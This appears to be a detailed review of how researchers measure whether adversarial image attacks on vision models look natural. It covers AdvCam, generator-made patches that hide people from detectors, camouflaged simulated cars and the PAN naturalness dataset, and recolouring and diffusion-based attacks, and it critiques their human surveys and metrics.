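How much AdvCam's edits harmed the images' appearance depends on how many of the originals people would have called natural and realistic. If that figure were 81%, the same as for the edited images, the edits would have made no difference, and the remaining 19% would reflect bad lighting, odd objects and careless clicking. If it were 98%, the edits would have led people to reject about one in six images they would otherwise have accepted. Both are possible, since people accepted 90% of the genuine images in Ma and colleagues' survey of road signs but only 58% in one of Nightingale and colleagues' experiments.

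PGD cannot serve as a substitute baseline because its noise may have been visible. The noise could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and Göpfert and colleagues found that adversarial noise often shows in uniform areas. If people noticed it on the smooth side of a mailbox, an edit that looked as natural as the PGD image looked only as natural as a slightly damaged photograph.

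Leaving out the originals may also have influenced the other answers. If participants saw the images in proportion to their numbers, more than a quarter carried a conspicuous patch. Next to such obviously unnatural images, a faintly strange mailbox may have seemed fine, though it might have seemed worse among clean photographs. The survey therefore establishes that AdvCam looks far better than an ordinary patch and about as good as moderate noise, but it doesn't establish whether AdvCam looks natural.

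### Patches from an image generator

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, tried another way to make patches look ordinary. An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture, such as people. Researchers had already made patches that hide their wearer from a detector, but they had searched for them pixel by pixel, which tended to produce lurid patterns.

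Hu and colleagues searched the output of an image generator instead. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. After training, the first network, G, turns a list of numbers z into a picture G(z). The search changes z, not the pixels, until the detector misses the person. In one of their generators, z has 120 numbers and the picture has 49,152 pixel values. Most combinations of pixel values are noise, but G mostly produces the kind of picture it has learned to make, such as a dog.

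This only works while the numbers in z stay close to those the generator was trained on, which were mostly near zero. Very large numbers give pictures that no longer resemble anything. Hu and colleagues therefore kept every number in z between −τ and τ. A smaller τ gives a more natural-looking dog but a weaker attack. When ten people ranked five patches made with different limits, the less natural patches misled the detector more. Hu and colleagues think this trade-off is unavoidable, because a detector trained on many real photographs has learned to ignore ordinary variation. If they are right, a paper's high success rate and high naturalness score mean little unless both were measured on the same patches.

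Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, did a similar search without access to the detector's internals. Their program makes small random changes to z, measures the detector's confidence that a person is present, and moves z towards the changes that lowered that confidence. The first patches were very abstract even though they came from the generator, so Lapid and Sipper added a term that rewards a patch when an image classifier recognises a particular kind of object in it.

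Lapid and Sipper then gave 40 people a definition of naturalness and had them rate patches from 1 to 7. They report the results as percentages for nine patches in three groups: 58, 74 and 85; 30, 12 and 0; and 54, 100 and 25. They announce a comparison with authentic images but report no scores for those images.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. If 0% stood for a rating of 1 and 100% for a rating of 7, all 40 people would have had to give the worst patch the lowest possible rating and the best patch the highest. That is very unlikely. More probably the scores are stretched to fit the nine patches, so that

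score = (m − m_min) / (m_max − m_min),

where m is a patch's average rating and m_min and m_max are the lowest and highest averages among the nine. A score of 100% would then mean only that no other patch did better. If the averages ran from 2 to 4, for example, a patch with a score of 74% would have an average rating of about 3.5, below the middle of the scale. Genuine photographs would have been especially useful here, since they would have given the top of the scale a fixed meaning.

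Hu and colleagues had included genuine photographs two years earlier. They ran two surveys, each asking 24 people to vote for every picture that looked natural. The first compared their patches with earlier ones. The published examples of their own patches got 67% and 75% of the votes, and the examples of earlier patches got 8% and 50%. The second survey mixed six of their patches with six real images. In the published example, all 24 people voted for the real dog and 15 (62.5%) voted for the generated patch. The first survey alone would have shown that their patches did better than earlier ones, but a reader could easily have missed that more than a third of people did not vote for one of them. Hu and colleagues acknowledged a "quality gap" and expected better generators to close it.

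Several later patch surveys included genuine images. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. Its patches came closer to the real-world images than any others its 114 participants judged. The participants had first seen examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch. Such examples make answers more consistent, but if they resemble the researchers' own patches, they also teach participants to accept those patches. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) describes two surveys of 30 people, the second of which mixed three photographs of cats with three generated patches. SCOOTER later made the distance from genuine photographs part of the definition of a successful edit. Some newer work uses no human judges. *MAGIC* (2024) counts a patch as natural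 if a language model's score for it reaches a threshold.

### A natural picture on a T-shirt

Hu and colleagues printed a 40 by 30 centimetre patch on a T-shirt and filmed someone wearing it next to a person in an ordinary shirt. Without the patch, the detector always found the wearer. With it, the detection rate fell to between 24% and 44%, depending on the place. The people surveyed saw the patch as a picture, not on the shirt. Lapid and Sipper's raters also judged from pictures.

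A picture can look natural on its own but odd on a garment. A photograph of a dog may well look normal on a T-shirt, since T-shirts with dogs on them exist, but it would look very odd on the front of a business suit or on a sheet of cardboard held against someone's chest. Rating the picture alone would give the same score in all three cases.

A patch's score as a picture can also understate how plausible it looks in use. A loud abstract pattern scores low because it looks little like a photograph, but plenty of shirts have such patterns and few passers-by would notice one. Hu and colleagues also made patches with a generator trained on anime faces, apparently because they meant to print the patches on clothes. An anime face looks normal on a T-shirt even though it resembles nothing in the real world.

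*AdvART* (2023), a paper on patches that resemble art, shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Twenty people scored images of patches and, for comparison, real images from 0 to 100% for naturalness and the absence of conspicuous patterns. *AdvART* concludes that its patch blends seamlessly into its surroundings, but participants saw the patches by themselves, so their scores don't measure blending. The rating also combines two properties that can conflict, since a photograph of a zebra is natural but has a conspicuous pattern.

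To test whether the shirt looks plausible, a survey would need photographs of people wearing it, some with the adversarial patch and some with a harmless picture of a dog from the same generator. If people accept the harmless dog but reject the adversarial one, the attack has made the picture less plausible. If they reject both, the print looks implausible even without the attack.

### "Semantically sound"

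Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, used yet another wording. They gave ten people altered versions of 50 handwritten digits and asked three yes-or-no questions: whether the altered images were semantically sound, whether the originals were similar to them, and whether anything visible in them explained the model's mistake. Participants were to judge soundness by the features of real digits, such as shape, distortion, contours and class. Unlike AdvCam's edits, these stay within a norm bound, but the same questions could be asked about visible edits.

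| Attack | Sound | Similar to the original | No visible cue for the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dia and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier generator-based attack (Zhao and colleagues) | 97.8% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| Earlier generator-based attack (Song and colleagues) | 85.9% | 79.3% | 71.8% |
| PGD | 76.7% | 66.8% | 42.7% |

A perfect score on every question suggests that the test was too easy to separate a good edit from an excellent one. The participants also saw the originals and clean reconstructions, which are copies the same generator made without any attack. These reconstructions would have been the right control for the generator's effect, but Dia and colleagues publish no scores for them.

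The PGD figures are more informative. People called 76.7% of those images sound, but they reported seeing no cue to what had gone wrong in only 42.7% of cases. If the same people answered both questions about the same images, then in at least a third of cases they called an image sound despite seeing such a cue. Soundness is therefore different from looking untouched, since a digit can be a perfectly good 7 and still have obvious marks on it.

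Soundness is also not quite the same as a preserved label. In a second pilot, Dia and colleagues changed words in short sentences. People called 83.7% of the altered sentences sound but only 60.4% similar in meaning to the originals. If people again answered both questions each time, then in at least 23% of cases they accepted a sentence whose meaning had changed. "Sound" seems to have meant roughly that a sentence made sense or, for digits, that the shape was a proper digit.

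### A cat on a car door

In a hypothetical example, someone prints a large, sharp photograph of a cat on vinyl film and sticks it to the door of a parked car. The pattern of the cat's fur makes the victim model fail to detect the car, though anybody walking past can see that it is a car. The answers below are fairly safe guesses.

| Wording | What the rater sees | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues: "natural and realistic"? | The car with the cat on its door | Mostly no, because cars rarely have cats on them |
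| Lapid and Sipper: how natural, from 1 to 7? | The cat by itself | 6 or 7, because it is a good picture of a cat |
| Dia and colleagues: semantically sound? | The car with the cat, and the original car | Yes, because the car keeps its shape and contours |

The same edit fails one survey but passes two others, one because the cat gets a high rating and the other because the answer about the car is "yes". Neither answer is about the combination of cat and car, which is the only odd thing about the scene.

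Even the first wording could give a different result with other raters. A rater would say yes if they took "realistic" to mean that the photograph is genuine, since there really is a cat on the door, or if they thought of a mobile pet groomer. The name of a grooming business above the cat might persuade most of the others. None of the three questions is about whether raters suspect a trick.

Replacing the cat with a rust stain would reverse some of the verdicts. People would probably rate a brown blotch with ragged edges lower than the cat if they saw it by itself, but most would find it natural and realistic on the door of an old car. An attacker's choice between the cat and the rust would therefore depend on whether the ratings were of the picture alone or the whole car.

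Genuine images are a useful comparison only if they match the question being asked. Photographs of real cats, like those in the latent-diffusion survey, would show whether the printed cat looks as realistic as a photograph. They would not show whether a cat picture looks plausible on a car door, since a real photograph would look just as strange there. A fair test would also include the same car with a non-adversarial cat picture in the same place, and the same car with a plain door.

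## Painted cars in a driving simulator: ratings, gaze and a trained predictor

Li and colleagues collected 2,688 images from a driving simulator for their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, including images of a plain car and of a car with a harmless picture on it. They asked people to rate how natural each image looked, recorded the raters' gaze, and trained a neural network to predict the ratings.

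### Twenty claims of naturalness

Li and colleagues first surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks, of which 20 (42%) claimed that their attack looked natural or stealthy. By their count, 11 of the 20 included no experiment to test this claim, and five tested it on people. Eleven papers, some of which also belong to those two groups, argued that their pattern closely resembles a natural image.

The tables in Li and colleagues' supplement suggest that tests were even rarer. They list no test for 14 of the 20 papers, only image metrics for one, and human studies for five. One of the human studies, for an attack called MeshAdv, asked people what object they saw, which checks whether the object kept its label rather than whether it looked natural. The other four asked about naturalness, including those for AdvCam and for the GAN-made patches of Hu and colleagues. Meanwhile the claim became more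 common, from 7 of 22 papers before 2020 to 13 of 26 from 2020 on.

### 40,320 ratings

The images come from CARLA, an open-source simulator for self-driving car research. They show seven kinds of car. One has plain paint, one has a harmless picture on it, and five carry attacks from earlier papers. Three of the attacks (AdvCam, DAS and UPC) start from an ordinary picture, such as a cat or a smiling face, while CAMOU and MeshAdv do not. Each kind of car appears at a crossroads and in a car park, by day and by night, at 5, 8 and 10 metres, from eight directions and four angles above the ground. That makes 7 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 8 × 4 = 2,688 images.

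Li and colleagues recruited 126 people, with an average age of 22, on a campus. Each participant looked at an image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The screen then went dark, and they rated the image by pressing a key from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). Each participant rated 320 images, and each image received 15 ratings before the researchers removed unreliable ones.

Participants were asked whether the picture was "natural and beautiful", which mixes taste with plausibility, since a rusty car is natural but few people would call it beautiful. The labels on the scale also describe quality rather than plausibility. A low score could therefore mean that a car looked fake, out of place or ugly. Participants also saw the plain car dozens of times, which gave them something close to an original to compare with. Passers-by don't have this comparison, though most know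 what cars usually look like.

Individual participants agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between images, was 0.22. It rose to 0.34 after Li and colleagues removed the ratings that fitted the rest least well, a step that raises agreement almost by definition. Averages are steadier than single ratings. If the coefficient ρ applies to single ratings, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

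R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which gives about 0.84 for ρ = 0.34 and ten ratings. The dataset can therefore rank images fairly well by average opinion, but an average reveals little about how any one passer-by would react.

### A harmless picture on a car

Li and colleagues emphasise that even MeshAdv, the attack rated most natural, averaged 2.77, far below the 3.93 of plain cars. Comparing the attacks with the harmless picture is more informative, but they show its score in a figure without discussing it. The accuracies in the table come from their check that they had reproduced the attacks correctly.

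| Car | Average rating | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.93 | 77.3% |
| Harmless picture | 2.85 | 66.8% |
| MeshAdv | 2.77 | 38.3% |
| UPC | 2.48 | 41.7% |
| AdvCam | 2.44 | 40.8% |
| DAS | 2.30 | 35.9% |
| CAMOU | 2.13 | 41.7% |

(The figure shows one example image of each kind, but its scores appear to be averages for the whole group. The values for plain cars and MeshAdv match the overall results in the text, and ten to fifteen whole-number ratings of a single image cannot average 2.48.)

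A harmless picture on the car lowered its rating by 1.08 points. UPC is the attack most comparable to this control because it used the same ten pictures, and it lowered the rating by a further 0.37 points. About three quarters of UPC's total drop therefore came from having a picture on the car, and the rest from what the attack added. This split is approximate because the harmless pictures may have differed from UPC's in size or placement. The ratings for MeshAdv and the harmless picture differed by only 0.08 points, but MeshAdv does not use pictures, so this difference does not isolate the effect of the attack.

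People give decorated cars low scores because such cars are unusual, whether or not the decoration misleads a model. Treating every car rated below 3 as a possible attack would therefore flag most harmless decorated cars too. The result also weakens the argument that an attack looks natural because it resembles a natural image, since even an unaltered natural image made a car look much less natural.

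The accuracies show that "unusual" and "adversarial" are not fully separate for the model either. The harmless pictures lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, although nobody had designed them to mislead it. UPC lowered it by another 25 points. Most of UPC's effect on accuracy therefore came from the attack, whereas most of its effect on ratings came from the picture.

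### Distance, light and angle

Distance, light and camera angle reliably affected the ratings, but whether the scene was a crossroads or a car park did not. Cars looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. According to Li and colleagues, changing the viewing conditions raised naturalness by up to 34.73%. From a rating of 2.3, for example, that would be a rise of 0.8 points, more than the difference between the best and worst attacks. But percentages are a poor unit for such a scale because they depend on where it starts. If the ratings had run from 0 to 4, the same 0.8 points would have been a rise of about 61%.

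The attacks may not account for all of this effect, since a plain car could also look less natural and less beautiful at night than in daylight. Measuring how suspicious a pattern looks at night would require subtracting its score from that of a plain car in the same light, at the same distance and from the same angle. The dataset allows this because it shows every kind of car under the same conditions.

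The order of two attacks could also change with the viewing conditions. UPC scored higher than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam scored higher at 10 metres and from some directions. Their overall averages differ by only 0.04 points, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. Still, a study using photographs taken at 10 metres could correctly report that AdvCam looks more natural, while one using photographs taken at 5 metres might report the opposite.

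The angle from which cars looked most natural is less certain. The paper gives a pitch (the camera's angle above the ground) of 0° and a yaw (its direction around the car) of 90°, but the supplement lists no pitch of 0°. The main text also swaps the number of pitch angles with the number of yaw angles. If it also swaps pitch and yaw here, cars looked most natural from directly overhead. An attack could gain nothing from that view, because the classifier that Li and colleagues used to measure attack strength recognised no plain cars from there.

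Li and colleagues propose a protocol to make later studies comparable. It uses ten images per attack, all in daylight at the crossroads and at 5 metres, with half of them viewed from overhead. They do not vary the distance because, they say, it does not change how the attacks rank, which is hard to reconcile with the reversal at 10 metres. The protocol would still improve on a few hand-picked photographs, but a claim that people overlook an attack in traffic would need evidence from greater distances.

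### Pikachu, flowers and gaze

The choice of picture also affected the ratings, though less than the viewing conditions did. Cats looked the most natural. When Li and colleagues replaced UPC's bird, AdvCam's Pikachu and DAS's smiling face with a cat, the ratings rose by 8.09%, 6.01% and 5.04%, or about 0.1 to 0.2 points. The attack's target model had no measurable effect on the ratings.

A separate survey of 28 people tested whether putting a picture on a car changes how natural it looks. Half of them compared every pair of the ten pictures and chose the one that would look more natural on a car. The other half chose the one that looked more natural in itself. The first group favoured the cat, the dog and Pikachu, while the second favoured the flower, the bird and the cat. Li and colleagues found that the two groups' preferences differed significantly. This is direct evidence against the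 patch surveys' assumption that a rating of a picture alone can replace a rating of the picture in use.

The first group, however, saw the car and the picture separately and had to imagine them together. Pikachu did well with this group, but participants in the main study, who saw it on the car, commented on the odd way it was attached. Perhaps the first group judged only whether such a picture belongs on a car, while the main participants noticed its position and fit.

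Eye tracking showed that people gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated and when more of it fell on the car. Li and colleagues measured how much fell on the car by mapping where people looked and adding up the part of the map that lay on it. They suggest that an attacker could make a pattern look more natural by guiding people's gaze elsewhere.

That advice assumes that gaze affects naturalness, but naturalness may instead affect gaze. Odd objects hold the gaze once people have found them, as Võ and Henderson showed with floating pots. Distance could also produce the link without either affecting the other. A car at 5 metres fills more of the picture than one at 10 metres, so more of the gaze lands on it, and near cars also received lower ratings. Comparing only images with the same distance and angle would help settle this.

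Li and colleagues discarded 27.58% of the gaze data, partly because some participants had looked at too small an area. This also weakens the data, because it removes some of the most concentrated gaze, and concentration was one of the two things the analysis was meant to relate to the ratings. DAS, the attack designed to escape human attention, did not produce gaze patterns measurably different from those of the other attacks.

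### How the Dual Prior Alignment network rates a car

Collecting ratings is slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues trained a no-reference metric called Dual Prior Alignment (DPA) to predict them. Interviews with participants shaped the network's design. Some said they had wavered between two ratings, and others said they had formed a vague idea of what each rating meant.

A standard image network, ResNet50, first turns the image x into a list of 1,000 numbers, f(x). For each rating ℓ from 1 to 5, DPA also stores a *prototype* z_ℓ, another list of 1,000 numbers. The prototypes start out random and take shape during training, so that z₁ comes to stand for a typical "bad" image and z₅ for a typical "excellent" one. DPA then compares the image with each prototype by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It converts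 the five similarities into probabilities:

p_ℓ = exp(cos(f(x), z_ℓ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(f(x), zⱼ)).

The predicted score is the average rating under these probabilities, ŷ = Σ ℓ · p_ℓ. Training minimises

L = L_S + 8 · L_R + 3 · L_A.

- L_S, the score term, is the squared difference between the predicted score and the mean opinion score.
- L_R, the rating term, is Σ p_ℓ log(p_ℓ / r_ℓ), where r_ℓ is the share of people who gave the rating ℓ. It is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the actual spread of ratings, so it distinguishes an image that everybody rated 3 from one that divided people between 1 and 5.
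- L_A, the attention term, is the squared difference between the map of human gaze and a map of the image regions on which the network's prediction depends.

The attention term is there because other networks often based their predictions on irrelevant background details. Grad-CAM, the usual way to map such dependence, measures how the output responds to the features at each location. Since the predicted score multiplies p₅ by 5 but p₁ only by 1, Grad-CAM would give too much weight to evidence for high ratings. Li and colleagues therefore weight each rating by its predicted probability.

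Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the probability formula as written cannot give any rating a probability above about 65%. The predicted score therefore stays between about 1.9 and 4.1, even for a car that every participant rated 1. This does not harm a rank correlation, but it makes DPA unsuitable for checking whether an edit has reached a fixed standard, such as an average of 4.5.

### SSIM, LPIPS and the trained network

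Li and colleagues compared 13 existing metrics with the human ratings to see whether any did as well as DPA, which had a rank correlation of 0.750 with the ratings. SSIM, a full-reference metric that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images, reached 0.457, and LPIPS reached 0.106. The best ready-made no-reference metric reached 0.274.

Most of DPA's advantage comes from training on PAN. A plain ResNet50 had a rank correlation of 0.115 without it and 0.692 with it. Adding the gaze term raised this to 0.712, adding the rating term instead raised it to 0.715, and adding both raised it to 0.750. HyperIQA, an existing quality metric, reached 0.725 after the same training. The test set held only a tenth of the images, about 270, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance.

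The networks scored lower on harder tests. In one, Li and colleagues left each of the seven kinds of car out of the training data in turn and had the network rate the omitted kind. In another, the networks rated 504 photographs taken with a phone.

| Predictor | Simulated cars | Kind of car left out of training | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.359 |
| LPIPS, retrained on PAN | 0.099 | 0.026 | −0.266 |
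| ResNet50, trained on PAN | 0.692 | 0.493 | 0.287 |
| HyperIQA, trained on PAN | 0.725 | 0.479 | 0.395 |
| DPA | 0.750 | 0.547 | 0.428 |

If scores and ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.750 means that the metric orders about 78% of random image pairs the same way people do. The share is about 69% at 0.547 and 65% at 0.428. Guessing would give 50%.

The middle column matters most for rating a new attack, because a new attack is not in the training data. In that column, DPA is only modestly better than SSIM, which needed no training. The first column overstates DPA's performance because a test image may differ from a training image only in distance or camera angle.

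The real photographs show a toy car. Li and colleagues stuck paper printouts of the patterns on it and photographed it in three places in their laboratory. The drop to 0.428 might come from the camera, the toy, the paper or the laboratory, so it is weak evidence of how DPA would rate a full-size painted car in a street. Five attacks, the newest from 2021, are also a narrow basis for a general predictor of naturalness.

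The study also used DPA to improve the DAS attack, by rewarding patterns that DPA rated as natural. Eleven new participants rated the results. Their scores rose by 18.93% with a medium weight on DPA's rating and did not change measurably with a low weight. For the highest weight, the paper again reports a rise of 18.93% and calls it significant, but the test statistic, F(1, 110) = 3.82, falls just short of the usual threshold. Optimising for DPA's rating can therefore make an attack look more natural to people, to some extent. But once an attack is optimised against a metric, a high score may only mean that the attack exploits the metric's errors, so new human ratings are needed to check whether it looks natural.

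### What a comparison with the original misses

Like other full-reference metrics, SSIM and LPIPS measure difference from the original rather than plausibility. A small picture of a toaster on the bonnet changes far fewer pixels than a new coat of blue paint but looks much odder. The original image doesn't show which colours cars usually have or what people put on bonnets, so a comparison with it cannot measure how well an edit fits its context.

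SSIM's moderate success on PAN may have little to do with plausibility. A car at 10 metres takes up fewer pixels than a closer one, so painting it changes less of the image, and people also rate distant cars as more natural. Plain cars also raise SSIM's correlation with the ratings. If people rated every plain car above all the others, a metric that ranked the plain cars first and everything else at random would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 across the seven kinds, not far below SSIM's 0.457.

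Li and colleagues offer another explanation for LPIPS's weaker result. Adversarial patterns are designed to distort the features that networks extract, so they may also distort a metric that relies on such features. SSIM uses no network and did better, which fits this explanation. Li and colleagues advise against measuring the naturalness of physical attacks with either metric, but consider SSIM the best substitute when DPA is not available. Fazlija and colleagues likewise found no full-reference metric that reliably tracked human ratings across six attacks that edited photographs by computer.

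In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) turned the eyes and mouth upside down in 140 photographs of faces and showed each face both upright and inverted. The edit looks grotesque in an upright face, but people hardly notice it in an inverted one. A metric that adds up pixel differences must give both edits the same score, because the differences are the same apart from the rotation. Fukiage points out that distances between network features have a related limitation, because they measure the size of a change and not whether it made the picture worse.

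Fukiage tested an alternative that uses image generators. Many generators learn by removing noise from pictures, and they make larger errors on pictures unlike their training pictures. Fukiage added noise to the original and to the edit, measured how badly a generator predicted the noise in each, and subtracted one error from the other. For the best of 25 generators, this difference had a linear correlation of 0.84 with the drop in human naturalness ratings for faces, and 0.64 for computer-rendered scenes with wrong shadows, reflections or lighting.

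The method still requires the original image, because the error for a single image depends mostly on its content and complexity. Deleting a shadow can lower the error even though it makes the scene less natural. Fukiage avoided this problem by rearranging parts of a picture without adding or removing anything. Painting a cat on a car door adds something, so the method may not work as well there.

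### Camouflage studies since PAN

Later papers still use some of the evaluation methods that PAN criticised. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) asked ten people whether each patch blended into its scene, and also reported SSIM and LPIPS as perceptual metrics. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) scored patches in robot scenes with several automatic metrics, including NIQE, which measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) used five no-reference metrics as part of its evidence for naturalness. One of them was HyperIQA, whose rank correlation with human ratings on PAN was only 0.164 before retraining. HyperIQA may do better on that paper's edited photographs than on PAN's painted cars, but the PAN result is a reason to check.

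*CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) generates a car's paintwork from a written description such as "colorful graffiti". In its study, 45 people saw pictures of a simulated car, also from CARLA, and rated how natural it looked on a scale of 1 to 5. The plain car scored 4.68, the CNCA camouflage 2.84, and four earlier attacks between 1.84 and 2.11.

PAN also rated DAS, one of those earlier attacks, which allows a rough comparison. DAS scored 2.63 points below the plain car here but only 1.63 points below it in PAN. Both studies used the same simulator and a five-point scale, but the wording, camera positions and other cars shown differed, so scores from separate surveys are not interchangeable. For example, CNCA's 2.84 cannot be equated with the 2.85 of PAN's harmless pictures, because the plain cars in the two studies scored 0.75 points apart.

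Lyu and colleagues did not test a car with non-adversarial decoration, so we can't tell how much of CNCA's loss comes from the attack and how much from covering a car in graffiti. They could easily have made this control with the same generator and description, leaving out the adversarial part.

Lyu and colleagues provide useful evidence on whether making an attack look more natural weakens it. They varied how far the adversarial part could pull the design away from the description, and used a separate set of ratings to rank the results for naturalness. The tightest limit gave the most natural design and the weakest attack. Loosening it a little made the attack much stronger and the design less natural. Loosening it further made the design even less natural and also weakened the attack. They describe this as a trade-off, but in their figures it holds only for the first step.

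Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, moved from the simulator to real photographs. Their method makes a vehicle look like its immediate surroundings or like something typical of the scene, such as water for a boat on a lake. They use SSIM only to check that the vehicle keeps its structure, which suits the metric better. To measure stealthiness, they asked people which of three methods best matched the reference area. Participants chose the new method in 53.1% of cases when the reference was the immediate surroundings and in 85.3% when it was something typical of the scene. In the remaining cases, they chose AdvCam or another earlier method.

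Fang and colleagues define stealthiness as looking coherent with the scene and not attracting attention, but they asked participants only about the match with the reference. In one of their examples, cars in a car park take on the look of trees. Such a car could match the trees perfectly and still attract attention. Participants also had to pick one of the three methods, so the preference of 85.3% could have arisen even if all three looked odd.

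Being hard to see is a different goal from looking ordinary, and it needs its own measure. A car painted like a hedge would be hard to detect, but it would look odd to a driver who noticed it. *SeamCam* (2026) tests metrics of detection difficulty by comparing them with people's judgments of which of two camouflaged objects is harder to detect. An older metric agreed with the majority only slightly more often than chance.

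None of these car studies used moving scenes. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used simulated driving videos to test shadows that mislead the software that keeps a car in its lane. Participants could raise an alert while watching. They missed the attack 85% of the time on wet roads and 80% of the time on clear days, and they raised no alert about as often when there was no attack. Their alerts therefore hardly distinguished adversarial shadows from ordinary ones. Shadows on roads are much more common than cats painted on cars, so participants would probably notice painted cars more often in the same test.

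## Recoloured and regenerated photographs: six attacks tested on 346 people

Some attacks alter an entire photograph instead of one object in it, either by changing its colours or by having an image generator redraw it. Most of their inventors described the results as natural-looking or imperceptible. Fazlija and colleagues tested six of these attacks with SCOOTER, whose definition lets edits differ from real photographs by at most 0.2 points on average, and all six exceeded that limit by a wide margin. They also scored the same photographs with GPT-4o and a set of image metrics, which allows a direct comparison between human and automated ratings.

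### Three ways to recolour a photograph

Hosseini and Poovendran's SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, shifts the hue and colourfulness of every pixel by the same amount. (An unrelated attack on face images has the same name.) The program tries up to 1,000 random shifts per photograph and stops at the first one that misleads the victim model. It starts by changing only the hue, then gradually allows larger changes in colourfulness. The shift doesn't depend on what the photograph shows, so one that turns a red umbrella green also gives faces a green tint.

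*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduced cAdv, an attack that recolours photographs using a network trained to colour black-and-white ones. The network receives the lightness of every pixel and a few "hints", which give the colour at particular spots, and fills in the remaining colours. The attack starts with hints from the original photograph, then adjusts their colours and positions until the result misleads the victim model. The false colours are smooth because the network has learned to keep colours within the outlines of objects.

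Bhattad and colleagues also tried to keep the colours believable. Their method divides the photograph into eight colour regions and calculates how certain the network's colour predictions are in each. It takes the starting hints from the four most certain regions, such as a grey road. This leaves the attack freer to recolour things that come in many colours, such as umbrellas. The method therefore takes some account of which colours suit the scene, though the certainty of the predictions is only a substitute for what a person would expect.

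Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took their colours from real photographs. They built a library of 20 colour sets for each of 150 kinds of thing. Given a new photograph, their program identifies regions such as sky or grass, picks a colour set for each, and mixes the sets in proportion to the regions' areas. It then recolours the photograph with

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H.

Here x is a pixel's colour as three numbers, μ is the photograph's average colour, and μ_H is the mixture's average colour. T is a three-by-three table of numbers, calculated so that the new photograph's colours vary in the same way as the mixture's. The program tries 50 mixtures, keeps the one that most misleads a model, adjusts T slightly to strengthen the effect, and repeats the whole procedure ten times.

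One weakness of the formula is that it applies the same T to every pixel, whatever object the pixel belongs to. The photograph as a whole therefore gets a realistic mixture of colours, but the sky won't necessarily get the sky's colours. In one example from Fazlija and colleagues, a photograph of a green lizard comes out with strong, unrealistic red colouring.

### Three ways to redraw one

The other three attacks use diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step. An attacker can run such a model backwards to turn a photograph into an internal code, change the code, and then run the model forwards to get a picture again. Changing the code tends to alter shapes and textures instead of adding grain.

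*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffAttack, which goes back five of the 20 diffusion steps and searches for a code that meets three aims. The first is to mislead a classifier. The second is to spread the diffusion model's attention evenly over the picture, so that the model no longer connects the object's name with the object's pixels. The third is to preserve the layout, by keeping the pattern of resemblances between parts of the picture close to the original. Going back further would give the attack more freedom to change the picture, but would also distort it more.

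Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an edit as a random draw from a product of two probability distributions:

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′).

The first factor, p_vic, is high for images that the victim model labels wrongly, and the second, p_dis, is high for images that resemble the original. Limiting straight-line pixel distance amounts to using a bell curve around the original as p_dis. In their attack, AdvPP, Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a diffusion model, which they briefly retrain on the original photograph alone so that it produces variations of that photograph. At each step in turning noise into a picture, the program also pushes the picture towards a wrong label, with a strength c that the attacker chooses.

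ACA searches the codes near the photograph's own code for one that misleads the victim model. To save time, it approximates the effect of a change instead of calculating it through every denoising step. The attack limits how much the code can change but not how much the pixels can, and Fazlija and colleagues describe the results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, usually with an abstract main object and a sparse background.

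### Evidence from the attacks' inventors

Hosseini and Poovendran relied on their own impression that their images look natural. Yuan and colleagues used NIMA, a no-reference metric that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality. Their edits scored 4.939 for technical quality, compared with 5.033 for the unedited photographs. But the six recolouring attacks in their comparison all scored between 4.718 and 5.008, so NIMA hardly separated them. Chen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance to indicate whether people would notice the DiffAttack edits. According to Fazlija and colleagues, ACA's inventors also relied on automatic metrics.

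The papers on cAdv and AdvPP did ask people to judge the edits. For cAdv, Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pairs of an edit and its original for three seconds and asked which was realistic. For the version of cAdv that SCOOTER later tested, people chose the edit 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also showed people such pairs, but asked which photograph a computer had modified. People wrongly chose the original in 16.9% of the cAdv pairs, 2.6% of the Natural Color Fool pairs, and between 25.4% and 31.2% of the AdvPP pairs, depending on c. People still identified the AdvPP edits in about seven pairs out of ten, although Zhang and colleagues call these edits "minimally detectable".

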